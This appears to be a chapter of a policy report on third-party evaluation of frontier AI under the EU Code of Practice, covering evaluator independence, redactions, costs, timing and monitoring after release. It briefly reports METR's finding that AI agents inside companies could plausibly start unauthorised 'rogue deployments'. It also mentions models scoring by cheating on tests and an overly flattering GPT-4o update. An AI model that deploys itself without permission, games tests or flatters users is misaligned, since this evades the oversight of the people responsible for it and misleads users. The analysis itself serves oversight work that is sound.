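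SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

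METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company to do so. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and that one argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI had fully automated it.

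The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot send away its supervisor, who works for a public body with legal powers. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. This would come much closer to Amodei's banking comparison, but placing two people at each of ten providers would take 20 of the 36 staff the AI Office's evaluation unit had in July.

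The Office is still forming its view of embedded evaluation. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027, and its call for participants asks what access evaluators should have, for how long, who should grade them, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report. It also asks how to count work done under confidentiality agreements, since these may make it hardest for the most experienced evaluators to prove their experience. The call cites GovAI's white paper on embedded assessments, Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations, and the Forum's letter as examples of existing proposals. If the Office concludes that embedded evaluation is the state of the art for some risks, signatories that don't use it may have to explain why.

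### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators with more access to a company's confidential information have less freedom to publish. An evaluator can publish everything it finds by testing a public model, but needs the company's permission to publish what it learns from reading training plans. METR's reports since 2025 show this trade-off developing.

METR read both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers of the redacted version still had to trust METR, which had seen what was removed. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR (2025).

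In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments highly robust. The companies could not block the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required their approval.

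METR acknowledges that any company could have left the pilot without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. Each company could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies, and says this affected both the pilot's design and which redactions it disputed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. Many careful authors would do the same, but they would not usually have to consider whether including such claims would put their future access at risk.

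Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive material. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

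METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This is much better than redacting material without saying so. If Heron's evaluator writes "we conclude that the risk is low, and most of our reasons are confidential", the AI Office knows to ask for the reasons, but an outside scientist still cannot check the conclusion.

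METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data for its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could have doubted Anthropic's judgement on the threshold, but with far less evidence.

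A regulator could resolve part of the conflict, because it can read confidential material without publishing it. The Code requires a provider to submit any available reports from outside evaluators with its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company could therefore sign a confidentiality agreement with its evaluator that keeps the most useful parts of the report from the AI Office too. The Office can demand documents under the Act, but only if it knows they exist, so every evaluation contract should allow the evaluator to give the Office the full report.

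### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, discusses how to ensure useful results now that companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. The distinction in its title is sound. Six people with staff badges at Heron's company have access, but they don't have evidence until they can say, for example, that they chose 200 of the company's test runs at random, compared them with the Model Report and found three that the report should have mentioned.

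In its October assessment, METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, but much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations, so both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain. More access could not have resolved questions that Anthropic itself could not answer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also finds that doubts remain about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

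Martino Lena calls access necessary but insufficient because providers make value judgements. An evaluator can watch a company decide when to stop testing without being able to show that the decision is wrong. But an embedded evaluator can record, for example, that the company stopped after the fifth test, and what it knew at the time. That record is useful to a regulator even if the evaluator has no view on whether five tests were enough.

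### The White House commitment

In the United States, outside evaluation depends on a promise from AI developers. In late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment that includes independent audits, internal controls on their models and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it.

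According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has voluntarily pledged that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

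A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Under the Code, the provider must also have the model tested and explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office. The deadline changes little for Anthropic, which already works with METR and Accenture. It could matter more for Meta, which refused to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's comparison showed no outside testing for Meta, although the company later took part in METR's pilot.

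Several large companies looking for auditors within the same few weeks may also strain a small field. They will compete for the organisations that European signatories need. If the specialists are busy, a company in a hurry will probably hire a big consultancy with plenty of staff and many other contracts with AI companies.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard, November 2026) looked for public evidence of such action. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety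 frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

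The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding. A company may have fixed a fault without announcing it, perhaps because an announcement would have told attackers where to look. It may also have already known about the fault and not credited the evaluator. The figure is still troubling, because nobody outside the company can tell whether an unannounced fix was made. If Heron's evaluator reports that a style of prompt gets past the filter, and the company says nothing, the next evaluator has to spend time checking whether it still works.

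The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In its August letters, the AI Office asked companies what they do with outside safety recommendations. It could build on this by asking each signatory to list every significant outside finding, and the company's response, in its Model Report, and to let the evaluator who made the finding test whether the repair works.

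## Cost, time and staff

Providers complain about the burden of assessments more than they publish information about it. The cost of an assessment has five main parts: developing the tests, running and rerunning them, paying outside evaluators, writing the documentation, and releasing the model later than planned. Estimates exist for the first four, but nobody appears to have published one for the cost of delay, which may be the largest.

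### What each part costs

Developing a test is mostly a one-off expense, but it can be a large one. Many tests need a human baseline, which means paying experts to attempt the same tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Twenty such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $480,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to take part.

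The AI Office is also paying for development. It issued a €9.08 million tender in six lots, averaging about €1.5 million each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots cover the four compulsory risks and "sociotechnical" risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that FAR.AI leads the group that won the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot, and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

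The cost of running a test depends mainly on the model and the length of the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. Running all the tasks once cost from about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to about $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures use list prices and leave out the discount for text that a model has already processed, so a provider testing its own model would pay less.

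A single run of an evaluation is rarely enough, because results can vary from run to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks that cost about $40,000. Running the comparison eight times to measure this variation would cost about $320,000.

The most complete estimate of compliance costs, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), is old and covers a stricter draft of the law proposed by the European Parliament. It assumed that a provider would add five people for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. Two of the five were expert red-teamers on annual salaries of €424,906, the highest the think tank found advertised, so their three months came to about €212,000. Outside evaluators and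 documentation would add to the cost.

For a model like GPT-4, the total came to about €1.03 million, or 0.22% of an estimated investment of €457 million. The percentage is lower because the investment includes chips that the company can reuse for later models. Hugging Face puts the training cost of frontier language models at $50 million to $100 million, and €1 million would be 1–2% of that. The Future Society also counted only work beyond what companies already did, and used its result to argue for stricter rules. Still, a cost ten times higher would be only about 2% of the €457 million investment.

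Most official estimates of documentation costs are for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. This is only a rough guide for general-purpose models, which have more uses to describe but whose providers have no equally detailed list of requirements to follow.

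None of these estimates includes human trials, but their cost can be roughly calculated. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 153 people could each attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of nearly 24,000 hours if everyone attended them all. At an assumed €20 an hour, their time would cost about €480,000. A trial with 250 people in each group, large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, would take 78,000 hours and cost about €1.6 million, excluding laboratories, materials and staff.

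| Part of the work | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests | €9.08 million for six lots | AI Office tender, reported by the Future of Life Institute |
| Running a long agent test once | $285 to $30,581 | Li and colleagues |
| Extra internal testing team, per model | €362,500 to €644,042 | The Future Society |
| Outside evaluators, per model | €101,162 to €410,201 | The Future Society |
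| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | The Future Society |
| Large human trial | About €1.6 million for participants' time | Calculation above |
| Delayed release | No published estimate | – |

Suppose Heron's company expects the model to earn $10 million a week. A four-week delay postpones $40 million in revenue. Most of that money may still arrive later, but if a tenth of it goes to competitors for good, the company loses $4 million, several times The Future Society's estimate for everything else. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for 2026 frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For a large provider, testing therefore costs little compared with training, and the time it takes matters much more.

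### When a test is worth its burden

The AI Office cannot demand a test simply because a provider can afford it. Proportionality, a binding principle of EU law, limits what the regulator may ask for. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how it might apply to model evaluations. The article appeared in *Science* in February and grew out of workshops that the AI Office held. Its authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, include AI Office staff and researchers from RAND, METR and SaferAI. An evaluation has to pass three steps:

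- **Suitable.** The evaluation must provide at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A saturated benchmark would probably fail this step.
- **Necessary.** No other evaluation provides at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
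- **Balanced.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the information gained. This depends on how risky the model seems, how large the provider is, and how far the provider created its own constraints, for example by choosing an early launch date.

Mougan and colleagues apply the steps to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods:

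| Method | What the model has to do | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit flaws that testers have planted, with the relevant code pointed out | Failure suggests low ability, but success is only weak evidence of danger | Low |
| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to those of human experts | At which stage the model fails | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
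| CyberGym | Find and exploit a large and varied set of flaws from start to finish | Ability in the most realistic conditions, with more statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can all pass the necessity step, because each provides a level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply. The AI Office could therefore start with HonestCyberEval and stop if Heron clearly fails. If Heron cannot exploit a planted flaw when testers show it the right code, it is very unlikely to find one on its own in a million lines. If Heron succeeds on HonestCyberEval, the AI Office could ask for BountyBench, and then for CyberGym if the risk were still unclear.

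This sequence saves the most money for weaker models. A model that has already broken into real organisations' systems would probably pass the first screen, so its provider might as well start with a harder test. (Two of the authors have a personal interest in the subject: Vasilios Mavroudis helped to create HonestCyberEval, and Dan Lahav holds equity in Irregular, which tests models' cyber abilities.)

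There is no accepted way to compare the information a test provides with the burden it imposes, which makes it harder to balance the two. One test may be more realistic while another has more tasks and gives a more precise score, and no common unit measures both realism and precision. Results also change with the prompts, tools and sample of tasks. Mougan and colleagues conclude that someone must make a value judgement about which differences matter, and they call for research on measures that would inform it.

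Suppose CyberGym would cost Heron's company €100,000 and reduce the chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model from 5% to 3%. The test is worth the money if a wrong release would do more than €5 million of harm (€100,000 divided by 0.02). But the two percentage points are a guess. If the harm could reach €10 billion, the test would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a wrong release by just 1 in 100,000. When the potential harm is that large, almost any informative test looks justified, so the calculation does little to help providers choose between tests. In practice, the necessity step may protect providers more, because it at least rules out an expensive test when a cheaper one would reveal as much.

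According to the article, the precautionary principle in EU law also gives considerable weight to continuing the tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. A provider that wants to stop early because of cost therefore also needs to show that the next test would add little.

### Four risks in 43 working days

The Code's minimum of 20 business days has to cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A company that tested the four compulsory risks one after another would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks.

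Some developers release models faster than four tests can be run in sequence. According to Li and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 43 weekdays later. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate of one major release about every 110 days, or about 79 weekdays. Even at that slower pace, the four tests would fill the whole gap between two models.

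If Heron's company wants to finish within 43 business days of completing a model, it has to test the four risks at the same time:

| Business days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Fix the version to be tested, set up access and run light tests |
| 6–25 | Four teams test the four risks |
| 26–33 | Estimate the risks and compare them with the tiers |
| 34–40 | Finish the Model Report and get internal approval |
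| 41–43 | Reserve |

The plan works only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the biology team reports on day 25 that Heron needs stronger safeguards. If these take 10 days to build and another 10 to test, the company cannot start on the decision until day 45. It can save time by testing earlier versions during training and preparing stronger safeguards before it knows whether it needs them.

Running the tests in parallel does not require four times as much labour, because a virologist can't take over the cyber tests and the company needs specialists in each risk anyway. A team that spends 20 of every 43 days on formal tests can use the other 23 to develop new ones. The company does need more computing power and engineering support during those 20 days, because all four teams need them at once.

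A company could also overlap its assessments, testing each model for 80 days and starting on the next after 43 days, with the same four teams. It would still release a model every two months, but each would reach customers nearly four months after it was finished. The difficulty therefore comes more from wanting to sell each model as soon as it is ready than from the pace of releases.

Some tests won't fit into 20 days. The eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial alone take up 40 business days. Even automated tests take longer than the computing itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff first set up access to the model and use a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable tools for it. They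 then run each test task six times, restart runs when the equipment or the task breaks, and check by hand any run in which the model may have got its score by cheating.

### Who has to do the work

Under the Code, testing teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three kinds of evidence for this: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; design of a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of relevant work. For a new field, equivalent experience in a neighbouring one is enough. These are indications, so a company could still hire a talented hacker without a degree. Teams must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeat runs, and engineers who can fix faults that make a model look weaker than it is.

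Few people have such qualifications, and the companies, outside evaluators and regulators all want to hire them. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission expects about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Even if all 40 joined the safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have roughly 80 people, fewer than the 100 the Code's chairs recommended.

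Hiring testers is not enough if nobody has to listen to them. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore divides responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. At Heron's company, it might work like this:

- **Oversight:** a risk committee of the board supervises the whole process.
- **Ownership:** the head of research manages the risks that come from building the model.
- **Support and monitoring:** a chief risk officer checks and challenges that work, and must not also be in charge of research or products.
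- **Assurance:** an internal auditor tells the board whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

A company that follows this pattern, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have divided the responsibilities properly. The European Commission text also requires the board to oversee whether the people given these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters because the head of research usually controls the chips. If the biology team needs a thousand of them for a week just before a launch, someone outside the research department has to be able to insist that the team gets them.

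Internal audit is the least familiar of these roles in AI companies, though it is routine in banks and listed firms. Internal auditors report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they review. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels. An audit of the model checks, for example, whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound. An audit of the surrounding systems covers matters such as access controls and monitoring, and an audit of governance covers who can approve or stop a release.

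They rate model audits as the most expensive and disruptive, and the quickest to go out of date. They rate governance audits low on all three counts. These ratings are judgements and include no prices, but they suggest that governance could be audited yearly and models more often. With a new model every 110 days, an annual audit of model tests would miss two releases out of three, whereas a review of who can stop a launch would probably still be accurate a year later.

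A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination led by an internal chief auditor, who can share sensitive information with outside specialists only when they need it. This costs more than having the safety team review its own work, but a team that designed a test will find it hard to notice that the test measures the wrong thing.

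### Small companies and large ones

Fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies. According to The Future Society's figures, compliance costs 0.42% of the investment in a model at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at ten times that compute, so the smaller provider's relative burden is six times as large. This supports the common complaint that such rules protect the largest companies from competition.

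However, an added cost of 0.42% is unlikely to decide whether a company enters the market when the model itself costs €234 million. The Code's chairs also assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the most intensive requirements in that draft were mostly feasible for big companies, though he did not think this settled every concern.

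The complaint will get stronger if training becomes cheaper and the threshold doesn't change. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that in 2026 a company could spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. If such a model cost €8 million and still crossed the threshold, €1 million of compliance work would add an eighth to that cost.

The Code offers small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750, some relief:

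- They may put less detail in the Model Report where their size requires it, and may be exempt from some reporting commitments.
- One board member can take on the oversight that a larger company gives to a committee.
- They can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with monitoring after release.

None of this excuses smaller providers from testing their models, which is right, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a company of 100 people. The relief therefore mostly reduces paperwork, one of the cheaper parts of the process. Shared tests would help more. The Code encourages providers to share methods and infrastructure, and if ten of them split the cost of a €1.5 million biology test, each would pay €150,000. But a flaw in the shared test would mislead all ten, so each company would still need some tests of its own.

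High costs may harm outside evaluators more than the companies they check. Hugging Face warns that academics, public safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ideas. Outsiders pay list prices and earn no revenue from the model. If one run of one test on one model costs $30,000, a university group may have to choose between testing one model properly and testing several badly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that small research groups face the same pressure and that private firms have begun to take over evaluation.

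### Will testing get cheaper?

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, according to Cottier (2025) in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Automation also makes it cheaper to check benchmarks for faulty tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI model to do this for about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark.

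Providers have to test their newest models, which are often more expensive to run. In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol cost $68, though their average scores were close (0.69 and 0.67). *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of ability had fallen but the overall cost of running benchmarks had not, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Running SWE-bench Verified on some of these models cost thousands of dollars.

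Longer tasks raise the cost further. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, on a task that takes a person a minute. It uses millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. If week-long tasks need a thousand times as many tokens as hour-long ones, and prices fell ninefold each year, it would take more than three years to offset the increase.

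Testers could save money by stopping sooner, but they would miss some of what a model can do. When AISI raised the limit in its cyber tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest tasks that the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. Li and colleagues found that the third hour of each run accounted for 51% of the cost and 21% of the solutions. That is poor value for ranking models, but the late solutions may be the most important results when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability.

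More sophisticated ways to save have the same problem. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts early in a run whether an agent will succeed, and preserves the ranking of the models while using far fewer steps. Another method, described by Hugging Face, keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, which reduces the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But it discards the hardest tasks, which would be the first to reveal a new ability. A provider can reasonably use such methods for light tests during training, but a Model Report that relies on them needs to show that they would have caught a rare or late success.

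Cottier points out that an ability that is expensive to test today will soon be cheap for many people to use. If it costs a tester $700 to get Heron to break into a network this year, an ordinary criminal may manage it for a few dollars next year. The company should therefore base its testing budget on what attackers will be able to afford while Heron is still in use, rather than on what they can afford at release.

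However high the token limit, a test cannot prove that a higher one would reveal nothing more. AISI is working on a practical stopping rule, in which evaluators raise the limit in steps and check whether the model still reaches harder tasks. If Heron solves 20 tasks at 5 million tokens, 31 at 50 million and 32 at 200 million, another increase will probably add little. If it solves 45 at 200 million, the company has not yet found the most Heron can do, and the safety margin has to allow for the ability that the tests have not shown.

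## Keeping an assessment valid as models change

A test result describes one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing time. An assessment can become out of date if the provider updates the model, another company retrains it, somebody gives it new tools or lets it work longer on each task, or people find a use for it that the provider never considered.

Even a routine update can make an assessment invalid. In a survey answer that the Future of Life Institute published in late 2025, OpenAI described rolling back an update to its GPT-4o model because the new version was overly flattering or agreeable. Such a change might not raise a model's score on any test of ability, but it could greatly affect the risk of harmful manipulation.

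### When a provider must update its Model Report

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for accepting the risks. The European Commission's text gives five examples:

- one of the conditions under which the provider said its argument would fail has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed, for instance through further training or more computing time per answer;
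- people use the model differently, or have built it into different products;
- a serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- outside developments have weakened the assessment, such as a better method of testing.

A company may therefore have to act even when it has changed nothing. Suppose a university publishes an elicitation method in September that adds 15 points to the biology scores of models like Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. Heron has not changed since June, but its score of 38% now understates what an attacker could get out of it.

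If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish a full assessment and the report before customers get the new version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define in days. After approving the updated report internally, the provider normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

Much depends on how a company interprets "materially". If Heron's company releases an update every month and each adds 2 points to the biology score, no single update looks important. But after six updates, the score has risen from 38% to 50%, which is where the company set its risk tier. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. The company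 could catch the drift sooner by comparing each update with the last version it assessed in full, instead of with the previous month's version.

A full assessment before every important update would be a heavy burden, since 20 business days of testing takes about a month. The Code therefore lets providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It also has a special rule for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed.

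### The rule for similarly safe models

A provider that wants to use this rule needs a safe reference model to compare the new model with. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
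3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A model from early 2025 can thus serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. This exception is narrow, because a new model can qualify only if it is no more capable than a reference model that is now well behind the most capable models.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three further conditions:

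1. The provider has looked for ways the new model could cause harm and foresees no scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model.
2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially raise the risk.
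3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

For each risk where the model qualifies, the provider does not have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the six-monthly reports are not required either. The provider must justify these exemptions in the Model Report.

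The condition on scores is strict because a new model can fail it by chance even if it is no more capable than the old one. If a company compares two equally capable models on six independent benchmarks, the new model has a 1 in 64 chance of scoring no higher on all six. The result therefore depends on how much error counts as negligible. If the company allows a difference of two standard errors on each benchmark, an equally capable model passes about 87% of the time. But on a test with 400 questions and scores around 70%, two standard errors are about 6.5 points, which is a large difference to treat as negligible. The company can reduce the error by using more questions and giving both models the same ones. It also has to add a safety margin for measurement errors, which makes the condition harder to meet.

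A reference model can lose its status, for example because outsiders discover that it is more dangerous than its provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it skipped. If Heron loses its status on 1 September 2027, the company has until 1 March 2028 to do this for every variant that relied on Heron. The Code separately requires a company to act when it no longer finds a risk acceptable, so the company cannot rely on the six months to keep selling a variant it knows to be dangerous.

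### A cheaper variant, new tools and a rival's model

Heron's company trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, on Heron's answers, and Mini scores lower than Heron on every benchmark. The company still has to check that Mini learned Heron's refusals as well as its skills, even though Mini looks like the ideal case for the rule.

Mini's low price also needs checking, because an attacker can afford more attempts with it. Suppose Heron solves a hacking challenge in 10% of attempts and Mini in 6%, but Mini costs a tenth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with Heron, an attacker can make ten with Mini, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. The Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the company should take this into account. Cheap repetition helps much less with growing a pathogen, so Mini could qualify for biological risk but not for cyber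 offence.

In another version, the company leaves Heron unchanged but gives it a web browser and control of a computer. Its benchmark scores stay the same because the questions do not require either tool. The rule no longer applies to cyber offence, however, because the company can foresee a new scenario in which Heron carries out the steps of an attack itself. Previously, a person had to carry out each step that Heron described. Leaving tools out of the comparison would be a mistake, even though the condition on known differences does not mention them, because Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools as a change that can undermine an assessment. Adding a calculator, by contrast, would hardly change any scenario.

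The rule is least useful to newcomers. Suppose a small company's first model scores lower than a competitor's well-known model on every public benchmark. Those scores alone do not show that the new model adds little danger. If the company can use the competitor's model only through a paid interface, it cannot see the weights, training data or filters, so it does not know whether that model is safe because its abilities are limited or because it has filters that the new model lacks. If the weights are public, the company can run its own tests on both models, though it may still lack other information needed for a full assessment. The competitor has little reason to share the missing information. The rule therefore mainly saves work for companies that already have an assessed model. This is hard on newcomers, but a comparison with a model they barely know would not be good evidence of safety.

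### What a provider cannot see after release

Once a model is on the market, its provider must monitor it for signs that a risk has become unacceptable. If the provider sells its own products built on the model, it must include them in this monitoring, but it knows much less about the products its customers build on the model.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A provider that had tested the system only in its own offices would have expected a better result. The article argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes stable risks and a clear division of roles, and that agents fit neither assumption well. Agents also widen the gap between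 what the model's provider knows and what the companies that build and use the agent know.

Even when requests pass through the provider's servers, their meaning may depend on context the provider cannot see. For example, if a customer's software asks Heron whether to open valve 3, the valve could be in a computer game or a waterworks.

Privacy limits what providers can learn from logs. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Some business customers also insist that providers keep no record of their requests. The Code suggests privacy-preserving logging and the analysis of metadata, such as the time and length of requests, but metadata is often ambiguous. If an account sends 40,000 long requests in one night, the user might be attacking a network or summarising a law firm's contracts. Once a provider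 has deleted its logs, it also cannot search them for earlier cases of a newly discovered kind of misuse.

### Monitoring models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The provider has no logs from copies that run on other people's machines. It also cannot update or recall those copies, or stop their users from removing the safeguards. Some of the monitoring methods that the European Commission's text suggests still work for such copies:

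| Method | Does it work for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms | Yes, if users choose to report |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Yes, but the provider cannot repair copies already downloaded |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Yes |
| Talks with the people affected | Yes |
| Searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes, for whatever becomes public |
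| Joint studies with researchers, civil society and regulators | Yes, and researchers can study the weights directly |
| Logs and metadata | Only if whoever runs the copy shares them |
| Records of broken usage rules | Only for cases that come to light |
| Monitoring hidden reasoning | No. The Code suggests this for models whose weights are not public |

Public searches are probably the best of these methods for noticing misuse of downloaded copies, but criminals seldom announce what they are doing, and malware rarely shows which model wrote it. An advantage of public weights is that any researcher can test the model without asking permission. Under the Code, releasing weights publicly counts as one way of giving outside evaluators access.

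However, a provider that finds a fault in an open-weight model cannot correct it in every copy. It therefore has to settle before release much of what a hosted model's provider can leave until later. It should assume that some users will remove the safeguards and add tools. The Code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how the provider distributes the model. A cautious provider could offer the model only through its own service for a few months, then publish the weights if monitoring finds nothing worrying.

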